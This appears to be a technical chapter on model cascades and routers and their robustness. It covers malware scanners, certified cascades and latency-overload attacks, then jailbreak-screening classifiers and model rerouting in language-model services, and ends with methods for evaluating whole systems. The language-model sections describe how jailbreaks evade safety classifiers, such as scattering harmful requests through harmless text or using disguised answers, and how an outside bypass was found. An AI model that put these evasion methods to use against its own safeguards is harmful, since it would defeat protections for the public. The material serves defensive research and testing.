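Ponte and colleagues tried 12 values of δ, from 0.0001 to 0.037, in each of three designs. The first trained both models on all the data. The second trained the static model only on files that the signatures had not settled. The third did the same and trained the dynamic model only on files in the static model's undecided band. These 36 configurations and the full pipeline made 37 in total. They set each configuration to raise false alarms on about 1% of harmless files and tested it on 17,495 malicious and 19,809 harmless files, leaving out files that the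 scanner could not process.

The full pipeline took more than 4 seconds per file on average, about ten times as long as most of the others, because dynamic analysis classified about 47% of the correctly classified files. The formula gives an average of 0.26 + 0.47 × 8.1, or about 4.1 seconds. With early acceptance, the static model classified about 80% of files and the signatures another 13%, so few files needed emulation.

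On unaltered files, early decisions also improved detection, because the dynamic model is less accurate than the static one. The fastest design to train, with filtered training data for both models and the widest early acceptance, detected about 96% of malware. Its dynamic model needed only 3,373 of the 67,611 emulation reports. The designs that used all the reports took at least 100 hours to train, mostly because of emulation.

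### Why early acceptance weakens the scanner

Ponte and colleagues then altered 700 malicious files by adding content that didn't change how the programs ran. They considered attackers who knew none of the scanner's parts, only the signatures, only the static model, or both the signatures and the static model. An attack on a file counted as successful if any of the available methods got the file past the whole scanner.

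The full pipeline was the most robust in almost every case, and the design with the most filtering in training was the least robust. Signatures were a surprisingly good defence while they stayed secret. In the full pipeline, they stopped about 75% of attacks when the attacker didn't know them, but only about 25% when the attacker did.

Accepting more files early weakens the scanner because attackers can get more malicious files through by fooling only the static model. If an attacker lowers a malicious file's static score to 0.02, the scanner accepts it immediately when δ is 0.037, but sends it to the emulator, which may still detect it, when δ is 0.003. Training the dynamic model on filtered data weakens the scanner further. At the widest setting, the dynamic model trained on the fewest reports stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it.

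Robustness peaked at middle values of δ, around 0.003 to 0.005, rather than at the smallest, probably because δ sets both thresholds. At the smallest value, the static model blocks only files with scores of at least 0.9999. An altered file with a score of 0.98 then goes to the less accurate dynamic model, which may clear it, whereas the widest setting would have blocked it immediately. A builder could instead choose the two thresholds separately, with a very low accept threshold and a less extreme reject threshold. Separate thresholds might raise more false alarms, and Ponte and colleagues didn't test them for the filtered designs.

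They make four recommendations:

| Main constraint | Recommended design | δ | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in particular | Both models trained on filtered data | 0.003 | Not the best on any measure |
| Computing power, in training and in use | Both models trained on filtered data | 0.037 | Weak against attacks |
| Computing power in use only | Both models trained on all data | 0.003 | Long training |
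| Robustness, with time to spare | Full pipeline | No early acceptance | Over 4 seconds per file |

The second recommendation seems unwise for a product that faces adaptive attackers, as antivirus software usually does. The third is more attractive for a large vendor because it keeps most of the full pipeline's robustness and the vendor can spread the training cost over many users.

All the robustness results are probably optimistic. Ponte and colleagues targeted only the signatures and the static model, or a substitute for it, then tested the altered files on the complete scanner. They didn't attack the dynamic model, and optimising an attack against the whole system would have meant waiting for the emulator at every step. They also didn't measure the effect of packing separately.

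### Early exits inside one network

A single network can also work as a cascade. *Triple Wins* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) adds output layers at several depths of one network. The network returns the prediction from the first output layer whose probabilities are concentrated enough on a few classes, so easy images skip the remaining layers. Because the output layers share the network's early layers, this takes much less memory than two separate models.

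Hu and colleagues trained every exit on both clean and attacked images. They report higher clean and robust accuracy than the same networks with ordinary adversarial training, using over 30% less computation. The original networks' scores on CIFAR-10 were modest; a ResNet-38, for example, had 83.62% clean and 42.29% robust accuracy. Because of these scores and because the tests used PGD, the results are mainly of historical interest.

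Their method of testing is still useful. An attack on the final exit may fail because the image leaves at an earlier one, so they attacked each exit separately and all of them together, then reported the lowest accuracy. One handwritten-digit network trained only against attacks on its final exit kept 98.14% accuracy when the attack targeted the second exit, but 60.50% when it targeted the first. Every exit that can give a final answer needs its own defence, as does every stage of a larger cascade.

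### Combining a certified network with an accurate one

Certified models usually lose even more clean accuracy than other robust models, which is a strong reason to use them only where they work well. *Certify or Predict* (Müller, Balunovic and Vechev, 2021) combines a small certified network with a large accurate one and uses a selector to choose between them for each input. On CIFAR-10, the combination reached 90.1% clean accuracy and 27.5% certified accuracy at a radius of 2/255. A builder can add the certified network to an existing model without retraining that model.

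The code for this method, eth-sri's *ACE*, offers two kinds of selector. One is a separate network. The other uses the entropy of the certified network's output, a measure of how widely its probabilities are spread over the classes, and keeps the input with that network if the entropy is low. The accurate network normally has no certificate because it is too large and wasn't trained for certification.

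A guarantee for the combined system has to cover both the certified network's answer and the selector's choice, because an attacker could otherwise switch the input to the accurate network. *Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to randomised smoothing. It certifies the selector and the network separately, and the system's certified radius is the smaller of the two. If the selector reliably picks the accurate network, the system returns that network's answer without a guarantee. If neither choice is certain, the system answers only when both networks agree.

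The table shows their results on ImageNet for ℓ2 changes of up to 1.0. A higher entropy threshold sends more images to the certified network. The last column shows the clean accuracy lost per point of certified accuracy gained, relative to the row above.

| Entropy threshold | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Clean points lost per certified point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accurate network only) | 83.4% | 0% | – |
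| 0.1 | 80.0% | 28.2% | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 75.4% | 35.8% | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 39.2% | 1.9 |
| 1.0 (certified network only) | 57.2% | 42.2% | 3.9 |

The first step is a very good trade. A builder willing to give up one point of clean accuracy for each point of certified accuracy should stop at a threshold of 0.2. The system still leaves many images unprotected. At a threshold of 0.1, the selector is guaranteed to choose the certified network for only 31.8% of images at this radius.

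This kind of cascade improves clean accuracy but doesn't save computation, because almost all of the computation goes to the many passes needed for smoothing.

### How certified parts can make an uncertified whole

A simpler cascade runs several certified models in a fixed order and uses the first one that can certify its answer. It reports that answer as certified, but Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that this claim can be false even when every model's own certificates are correct.

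For example, suppose each input is a single number and an attacker can change it by up to 1. Model A labels numbers up to 5 "horse" and larger numbers "deer". Model B does the same, but with its boundary at 7. Each model certifies its label only when the input is more than 1 away from its own boundary, so all its certificates are correct.

| Input | Model A | Model B | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
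| 5.5 | Deer, not certified | Horse, certified | Horse, "certified" |
| 6.2 | Deer, certified | Horse, not certified | Deer, "certified" |

At 5.5, the input is too close to model A's decision boundary to certify that model's prediction, so the cascade moves on to model B and returns a certified "horse". The attacker then adds 0.7. Model A's prediction can now be certified, so the cascade stops there and returns a certified "deer". Each model predicts the same class for both inputs, but the attack changes which model's prediction the cascade returns, and neither model's certificate covers that change.

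Mangal and colleagues designed an attack on this weakness and tried it on published cascades for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. In the worst case, it could change the answer on 88% of the inputs that a cascade had classified correctly and reported as certified. One cascade had a reported certified accuracy of 97% on the test set, but its accuracy under attack was 11%. The cascades' accuracy under attack was almost always lower than the certified accuracy of their best single model, so adding models had made them less robust.

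A sound combination has to guarantee the final answer for every permitted change, including changes that affect the choice of model. One way is to certify the selector, as Müller and colleagues do. In the example, this would show that a change of 0.7 can make the system use model A's answer, so the system would not issue a certificate at 5.5. Another way is to let all the models vote, which Mangal and colleagues prove can be sound. If two of three equally weighted models certify "horse", neither can change its vote within the radius, so "horse" keeps its majority whatever the third does. But voting runs every model on every input, which removes the cascade's saving in computation, and it helps only if enough models agree.

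### Attacks that overload the costly stage

An attacker may want to delay a model's answers or make it use too much energy, without caring what the answers are. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys such attacks, which make the model do more work. Unlike an ordinary denial-of-service attack, which floods a service with requests, these attacks can use a normal number of normal-looking requests that each take unusually long to process. Limiting the number of requests may therefore not stop them.

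A cascade is an obvious target for attack because its cost depends on s. The GateDrain experiments changed images by up to 8/255 so that the small model became less confident and passed them to the larger model.

| What the attacker can use | Passed on normally | Passed on under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge of the small model and threshold | 46.3% | 99.9% |
| Only whether each image was passed on | 46.3% | 88.5% |
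| A similar model to practise on | 46.3% | 69.4% |
| One fixed change, reused on every image | 45.9% | 78.8% |

The attack in the second row needed at most 31 observations per image. Attackers could probably make them by timing the replies, since the large model takes about 20 times as long as the small one. Gu and colleagues didn't test this over a real network. Attackers with full knowledge could send almost every image to the large model with a change of 0.5/255. Attackers who can choose their own images don't need to alter them. If they pick eight ordinary images at random, there is a 99% chance that the small model will pass on at least one. Making the small model more robust would therefore solve only part of the problem.

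Sending every image to the large model roughly doubles the average computing time, from 13.9 to 28.7 milliseconds. The effect on other users can be much larger because they share a queue. Suppose the service receives 50 requests a second and the large model can process 36.5. Normally about 23 requests a second reach it. If attackers send half of the 50 requests and all of theirs are passed on, the large model receives about 36.5 a second, its full capacity. In Gu and colleagues' simulation, this attack raised the 99th-percentile delay for ordinary users' requests to the large model from 166 to 1,737 milliseconds. With 30 requests a second, the same attack raised it by only 60%, so spare capacity is a useful defence.

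Filtering the images helped little. Gu and colleagues tried 12 settings of methods such as compression, blurring and added noise. With the best one, the small model still passed on 85.6% of images when the attacker didn't know about the filter. Attacks designed for each filter raised the share back to at least 99.8%. Some filters also made the small model less accurate and less confident on ordinary images.

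Limits on access to the large model worked better, but they made the service worse for some ordinary users. A per-account limit failed when attackers spread their requests over 250 accounts. Giving priority to logged-in users reduced their delay to 77 milliseconds but made everyone else wait much longer. Adding reserved capacity and an overall cap on requests from users who hadn't logged in kept delays short for both groups. However, the cap also refused 52% of those users' legitimate requests, which got the small model's answer instead. This reduced estimated accuracy over all ordinary requests from 89.7% to 85.5%. A plain overall cap did almost as well at this setting, so a small service could reasonably start with that.

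### Overload in systems with several branches

The damage can be greater when one input creates many tasks for later models. *AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied systems such as a traffic camera, where one model finds objects, then passes people to a face-recognition model and cars to a licence-plate model. Processing a car takes about 32 times as much computation as processing a person. The attack identifies the branch that uses the most computation and alters the image so that the first model finds huge numbers of objects to send there.

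On a version built from fully trained models, ten attacked images increased the number of plate-reading tasks from 6 to 9,315. The system's speed fell from 0.578 images a second to 0.006, or about one image every three minutes. Li and colleagues tested several defences:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Higher confidence threshold for detected objects | 40% fewer tasks, but only 0.009 images a second |
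| Higher threshold, and processing tasks in batches | 0.018 images a second |
| Limited queues that drop excess tasks | 0.29 to 0.40 images a second, with about 96% of tasks dropped |
| Noise or smoothing, with 10% of images attacked | 0.16 to 0.18 images a second, compared with about 0.66 without attacks |
| Trained filter, with 1% of images attacked | Normal speed in three of five runs, less than half in the other two |

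Raising the confidence threshold did little because the attack produces false objects with high confidence. Limiting the queues restored much of the speed, but limited queues can drop real cars as well as false ones. Li and colleagues conclude that a traffic camera would miss 96% of passing vehicles during an attack. That figure is plausible if the queue drops real and false cars at the same rate, but they didn't count the real cars separately.

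They propose giving each branch a work budget based on its normal share of the traffic, and monitoring for unusual use of the branches that need the most computation. They haven't tested either measure. Gu, Gao and colleagues' survey explains that the position of such a limit matters. Limiting the tasks that enter the plate-reading model saves computation, but limiting the number of plates it reports does not, because the model has already run by then.

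The malware scanner has the same weakness. One emulator that takes 8.1 seconds per file can process about 10,700 files a day, so an attacker who can produce files in the undecided band could use up that capacity with little effort. Ponte and colleagues found that their attacks slowed the scanner even when the attacks didn't evade it.

With any limit, the builder must also decide what happens to an undecided input when the costly stage is full. Returning the cheap model's answer is reasonable for a service that labels holiday photos. In a malware scanner whose costly stage is an emulator, it would let an attacker fill the emulator with junk and then send a malicious file that only the emulator could have caught. Holding undecided files until the emulator is free would be safer, though some users would have to wait.

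## Screening and rerouting requests in language-model services

Companies that offer language models to the public, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, also use routers and cascades. Attackers usually want a correct answer that the model is supposed to withhold, such as instructions for making a weapon. A prompt that gets the model to give such an answer is called a jailbreak.

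### What clean and robust accuracy become

For a language model, clean accuracy is the share of harmless requests that get a useful answer, and robust accuracy is the share of jailbreak attempts that fail. Refusing a harmless request therefore lowers clean accuracy.

The exchange rate k still works with these substitutions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes safeguards that Anthropic built for Claude. In automated tests, they reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, and they raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The threshold for k is therefore about 0.38 ÷ 81, or 0.005, compared with 0.29 for the ResNet-18 pair. If a successful jailbreak does 1,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary refusal, the safeguards are worthwhile when more than about five requests in a million are jailbreak attempts. The safeguards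 disrupt ordinary traffic so little because the classifiers block only a narrow range of subjects, whereas adversarial training changes how a model treats every image.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Attacks on text prompts are not confined to a fixed radius, so an attacker can reword a request, translate it, or spread it over a long conversation. No tester can search all the possibilities or certify that none of them works, so the measured success rate depends heavily on which attacks the tester collects. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, 86% of one collection of attacks succeeded against Claude models with safety training but no classifiers, compared with about 14% of another. The researchers had removed prompts from the first collection if they failed even on a model without safety training. In the second, people had often reworded the questions so heavily that even a model without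 safety training gave harmful answers only about 16% of the time.

Successful attacks also differ greatly in how much harm they do. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk work such as penetration testing, lower-risk work such as scanning public systems, and harmless work such as debugging. A penetration test is legitimate if the system's owner has agreed to it, which the classifier can't easily check. The harm also depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks uses the software flaw Log4Shell as an example. A jailbreak that revealed it in December 2021, before other tools could find it, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would now score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

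A single harmful answer may be of little use to someone who needs help with many steps. If an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer to each question, the chance of getting ten in a row is about 0.6%. Anthropic's researchers therefore worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous field. An average success rate of 5% is far worse if it comes from one method that nearly always works than if it comes from scattered lucky attempts.

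Some jailbreaks also make the model less capable. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the 2026 successor paper, tested two such jailbreaks on a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 got 74.2% right without a jailbreak, 49% with one of them, and 32.3% with the other.

### Screening requests and answers

The 2025 system uses two classifiers. One checks the request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. The developers train both on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The chemical-weapons version, for example, permits explaining the properties of household chemicals but forbids the purification of restricted chemicals. A language model generates sample requests and answers from the list, and the developers add translated, reworded and disguised versions. To cover a new danger, they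 can change the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

Sharma and colleagues first tested a very strict prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, with rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a jailbreak that answered all ten with even half the detail of an unrestricted model. One participant seemed to succeed because a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged the answer. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which was too much for a usable product.

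The later version, which produced the results above, used smaller classifiers and a much longer list of permitted subjects. The researchers set its thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks as possible while limiting false alarms on harmless requests, much like the Neyman-Pearson criterion. The system increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

The 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals represents only about 19 of 5,000 conversations, and the true figure could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.55 points. It also applies only to a screen for chemical weapons. A version that used the prototype's broader list, which included biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, had a false-alarm rate of about 1.74%.

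### A cheaper successor

Further testing showed that attackers could evade the classifiers by scattering a harmful request through harmless text, or by getting the model to answer in disguised language that made sense only alongside the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* addresses both attacks with an "exchange classifier", which checks the request and the answer together. The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the older pair of classifiers, so the researchers turned it into a cascade.

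In the first cascade, a small classifier checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one. The small classifier used about a third as much computation as the larger one, so the cascade used on average about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the computation of running the larger classifier on everything, with most of that coming from the small classifier.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of numbers the main model has already produced while writing its answer. The probe needs almost no extra computation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, so the average computation falls to about 0.055, an eighth of the first cascade's. For that traffic, the system averages the scores of the probe and the larger classifier, whose mistakes overlap less than those of two separate classifiers.

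In the table, a jailbreak is high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model.

| System | Relative computation | High-risk jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
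| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is very large, but the gain in robustness is less certain. If the final system were no better than the first, we would expect about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests.

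No participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak that drew near-complete answers from the two-classifier cascade, but outside experts later found one, using automated tools and considerable effort. The final version may have a similar weakness, because an attack that the probe misses never reaches the larger classifier. The human testers did at least attack the complete system, which Ponte and colleagues couldn't do with their malware scanner.

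The refusal rate fell from the 0.38% reported in 2025 to 0.05%, but the new design probably isn't the main reason, because a newer version of the old design already had a rate of only 0.073%.

### False alarms at a million requests a day

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 20 are serious jailbreak attempts, and its classifier catches 19 of them. At a false-alarm rate of 0.38%, the service refuses about 3,800 harmless requests a day, and one alarm in 200 is real. At a rate of 0.05%, it refuses about 500 harmless requests, and one alarm in 27 is real. Staff could reasonably review 500 alarms a day, but 3,800 would take a large team.

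The cascade makes the lower refusal rate possible. The probe flags 5.5% of traffic, or about 55,000 requests a day, and the second stage clears all but about 500 of them. Without the second stage, the service would have to use a much less sensitive probe or refuse all 55,000 requests.

These refusals affect some users more than others. If 10,000 of the requests are about chemistry and account for half of the 500 false alarms, 2.5% of chemistry requests are wrongly refused, compared with 0.025% of all other requests. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms increased more noticeably on chemistry questions. A builder should therefore measure refusals separately for each group of users with a legitimate interest in the restricted subjects.

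### Sending flagged requests to another model

Like an image router, a language-model service can send flagged requests to another model instead of refusing them. The service may choose a less capable model because an attacker would learn less from its answers.

OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Its first example was users showing signs of acute distress, rather than attackers. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and in OpenAI's tests they followed safety guidelines more consistently. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that month in a statement reproduced on Willison's blog (2025) that the switch applies to one message at a time and that ChatGPT names the active model if the user asks.

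In 2026, OpenAI began sending suspicious cybersecurity requests from its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, some of the checks initially applied to whole accounts, so a false alarm could affect more than one request. Users could regain access by verifying their identity, and OpenAI planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases.

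Anthropic built rerouting into its Claude Fable models from their launch in June 2026. The table compares the services, using Anthropic's launch announcement and its current help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

| Service | What triggers the switch | Which model answers | What users learn | Reported false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2025 | Sensitive or emotional conversations | A reasoning model or GPT-5 | The active model, if they ask | No figures |
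| GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Signs of cyber misuse | GPT-5.2 | A notice, first in a test version of the command-line tool | "Occasional"; very little traffic rerouted |
| Claude Fable 5 at launch | Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities | Claude Opus 4.8 | A notice every time | Some; under 5% of sessions rerouted |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Offensive cybersecurity, much advanced biology, or some AI development | Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for the rest | A notice and a label on the answer | Lower for biology and AI development than for cybersecurity; no rates |

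The 5% figure for Fable 5 includes requests that Anthropic meant to reroute, so it isn't a false-alarm rate.

Anthropic deliberately flags many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier reaches only low-risk material. It calls this a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company widened the screen after Amazon researchers found a way around it. A new classifier blocked their method in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models could find the same software flaws, so the bypass gave attackers little. The bypass still led the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic had to withdraw the model for more than two weeks. Builders should include such consequences when they estimate the harm from an error under attack.

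Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked so that people could use the model for other subjects sooner. In August, it relaxed this restriction to make the model more useful for biology. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), researchers described the permitted uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in tests. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests but doesn't give detection rates, so it isn't clear how much the change reduced robustness.

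The right screen also depends on the model it protects. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Claude Opus 5.5 sends advanced biology requests to Opus 5, while Opus 5 answers such requests itself because it is less capable in biology. Verified users can get looser screening, which makes sense because verification lowers the share of attacks within a group, and therefore k.

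### Visible switches and what they reveal

If a service tells users when it switches models, attackers also learn that a classifier has caught them. Anthropic at first hid Fable 5's safeguards for AI development. In a statement that Willison reproduces, it explained that visible safeguards have to be more robust because people can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause few false alarms. Anthropic then reversed the decision, calling it "the wrong tradeoff". The reversal seems right, because a user who doesn't know that a weaker model has answered may rely on a worse answer, and Carlini and Wagner's results suggest that secrecy would not have protected the classifier for long.

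A service can make probing more expensive instead. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developers pay for some requests that the classifiers block before the model writes anything. The charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. Anthropic charges only in categories where it has measured few false alarms, such as biology, and not for cybersecurity. Charging for blocked requests follows Raff and colleagues' advice to raise attackers' costs, and restricting the charge to these categories limits how often honest users pay for the classifier's mistakes.

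Rerouting also needs spare capacity. If the second model is overloaded, Anthropic's system returns a refusal, so during busy periods a harmless request flagged by mistake can be refused instead of answered by the second model. After a switch, the system sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the second model for about an hour, to avoid running the first model and blocking it again. The checks also cover files and search results, so a user can trigger a switch without typing anything suspicious.

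### Using more computation to resist attacks

Giving a reasoning model more computation to reason with can also make it more robust. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini without adversarial training. More reasoning improved robustness against a variety of attacks, and in many cases the attacks' success rate approached zero. Operators can adjust the amount of reasoning for each request. If a service gave ten times the usual computation to the 5.5% of requests that a probe flagged, its average computation would rise by about 50%.

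Extra reasoning worked much less well against altered images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, note that it reduced the success rate of one set of image attacks on OpenAI's o1-v only from 46% to 39%. They suspected that a model must understand an attacked image fairly well before it can reason about the image or follow instructions.

To test this, they compared three related models with different amounts of adversarial training. Each image contained text that the attacker wanted the model to repeat, and the attacker could also change each colour value by up to 16/255. They then added an instruction to ignore the text. The table shows the attacker's loss after 300 steps. A higher loss means the model was further from giving the attacker's answer.

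| Model | Adversarial training | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Image-processing part only | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction helped only the most robust model. Tests that increased computation showed the same pattern. A larger reasoning model, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, gained little from more reasoning until the researchers adversarially trained the part that processes images. For images, extra reasoning therefore adds protection mainly when the model is already robust.

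Longer reasoning can even be harmful if attackers can see it. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu and Xiang (2025) found that smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, also became more robust with more reasoning. But when attackers could see the reasoning, more of it consistently made the models less robust. Hiding the reasoning reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because attackers may still be able to extract the reasoning or target models that use tools while they reason.

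## Testing the whole system and keeping it tuned

A combined system can fail even when each of its models passes its own tests, because an attacker can target the part that connects them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in Gmail's malware scanner. The scanner first compares an attachment with signatures of known malware. A small model called Magika then identifies the file type and sends the file to a scanner for that type. Google had published Magika with the same weights Gmail used, so outsiders could study it on their own computers. Changing 13 bytes of a malicious file fooled Magika in 90% of cases. In a proof of concept, misrouted malware got through the whole pipeline without having to fool the scanner for its type. Gmail now uses a more robust version of Magika, and even an attacker with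 ample resources has to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

### Attacking the assembled system

The tester first needs a single program that takes an input and returns the answer a user would get, including the effects of any detector, router or time limit. Every altered input should go through this program, whichever part of the system the attack targeted.

Scoring the detector and the models separately can't replace this test. Suppose a robust model withstands attack on 41 of 100 inputs, and an attacker can get 10 of the 100 past the detector and fool the standard model. Multiplying the scores gives an estimate of about 37 correct answers from the router. The true number could be as low as 31, if the robust model would have classified all 10 of those inputs correctly. The error can be larger if the detector was scored on attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

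The tester should run four kinds of attack:

1. Attack the complete system, using a smooth substitute for the router's abrupt switch between models.
2. Attack the weakest path. With a detector-based router, this means fooling the standard model while keeping the detector's score below its threshold.
3. Attack each model alone, then submit the altered inputs to the complete system.
4. Run at least one attack that uses only the system's outputs, and repeat the attacks that start from random changes.

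An input counts as an error if any of these attacks succeeds on it. Two attacks might each leave 60% of answers correct, but if they succeed on different inputs, the system withstands both on only 20% of inputs. An attack that chooses a route at the start and never updates it isn't enough, because the altered input may end up on another route. *Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its test of a routed system.

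Even a test designed for a specific defence can miss its weaknesses. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports attacks that defeated or seriously weakened 13 published defences, almost all of which had already faced attacks described as adaptive. One detector, with a claimed detection rate of 71% on CIFAR-10, looked for images whose scores changed unusually when it added noise. The researchers reduced its detection rate to 0% by altering each image so that the model's raw scores, averaged over the noise, matched those of an ordinary image from another class.

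Another defence, which combined several deliberately different models, had a reported robust accuracy of 48%, but most of this apparent robustness came from stopping the attack too early. Tripling the attack's step size reduced the accuracy to 26%, and running 250 steps instead of 10 reduced it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times reduced it to 7%, and repeating a different type of attack a few times reduced it to 0%.

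Reported results can still overstate how robust a defence is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 language-model defences, with attack success rates above 90% for most of them, although most had originally reported rates near zero. Combining defences doesn't remove the need to test the whole system. *Landseer* (2026) notes that the combined effect of several defences is hard to predict and that earlier studies mostly tested only two at a time.

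### When hidden gradients mislead a test

Most strong attacks use gradients to decide how to change an input. If a system's gradients are missing or unreliable, these attacks can fail even though a harmful change exists. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three causes. Some systems contain a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding or a hard switch. Others make random choices, so a gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. Others involve very long calculations, in which gradients can shrink almost to zero or become extremely large.

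Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine defences they examined relied on hidden gradients. One of these, PixelDefend, cleaned each image before classifying it and had a reported robust accuracy of 46%. They reduced this to 9% by running the real cleaning step but replacing it with a simpler function when calculating gradients. For defences that used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many runs.

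Gradients can also disappear by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in voting-data classifiers, which were often completely confident in one answer, and traced the problem to the limited precision of computer arithmetic. A detector, router or blend that includes such a model may look robust because of these zero gradients.

The following results should make a tester suspicious. Most come from Athalye and colleagues, Tramèr and colleagues, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a widely used checklist.

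| Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a repeated one | The repeated attack is getting stuck |
| An attack without gradients beats one with full access | The gradients are misleading |
| Random changes find errors that the gradient attack misses | The gradient attack is failing |
| A larger attack radius doesn't increase the success rate | The attack isn't using the extra freedom |
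| Some inputs survive unlimited changes | The attack is failing, since it could replace the whole input |
| Doubling the number of steps finds many more errors | The attack stopped too early |
| An adaptive attack barely beats one that ignores the defence | The attack isn't properly adapted |
| The attack fools a substitute but not the real system | The substitute leaves out something important |

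Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned several of these signs into automatic checks. They recommend checking for missing or unstable gradients on a few inputs before running the full attack. They also found that four popular attack libraries returned the last image tried, even if an earlier one had fooled the model, and that AutoAttack returned the original image when it failed to fool the model. When a tester runs AutoAttack on one model and submits the results to the complete system, some of the "attacked" images are therefore unaltered.

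A tester can also check an attack by running it on a model with a known weakness. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) retrain only the last layer of a classifier, so that each test image is certain to have an adversarial example within the attack radius. An attack that can't find these examples is too weak to show that the original system is robust. The original tests of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this check.

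A system with a detector needs two versions of the check. In the first, the planted examples escape the detector. In the second, the attack has to find examples that the detector flags. An attack that passes only the first may be ignoring the detector. Passing both does not prove that the system is robust. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of testing methods, concludes that no single procedure yet handles hidden gradients in every kind of system.

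### What a release decision needs

The release report should give clean and robust accuracy with confidence intervals. If a system gets 52% of 1,000 attacked inputs right, the 95% interval is about 49% to 55%, so the test doesn't establish that the system meets a 50% minimum. The same result on 10,000 inputs would establish this, because the interval narrows to about 51% to 53%. The interval accounts only for chance in which inputs were tested, so a better attack could still push robust accuracy below it.

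Comparing two systems takes more data than most people expect. If both systems process the same original inputs, the number needed is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,q}{g^2}$$

Here g is the difference in accuracy, and q is the share of inputs that exactly one of the systems gets right. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The table applies the formula to a one-point difference and compares the result with testing each system on separate inputs.

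| Comparison | Inputs needed |
|---|---|
| Same inputs, q = 5% | 3,900 |
| Same inputs, q = 10% | 7,800 |
| Same inputs, q = 20% | 15,700 |
| Separate inputs, accuracies of 94% and 95% | 8,200 per system |
| Separate inputs, accuracies of 50% and 51% | 39,200 per system |

Testing both systems on the same inputs therefore takes much less work, especially for robust accuracy. The tester should still attack each system separately, because the most damaging change to an image may differ between them. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, then uses only the inputs that one system got right and the other got wrong.

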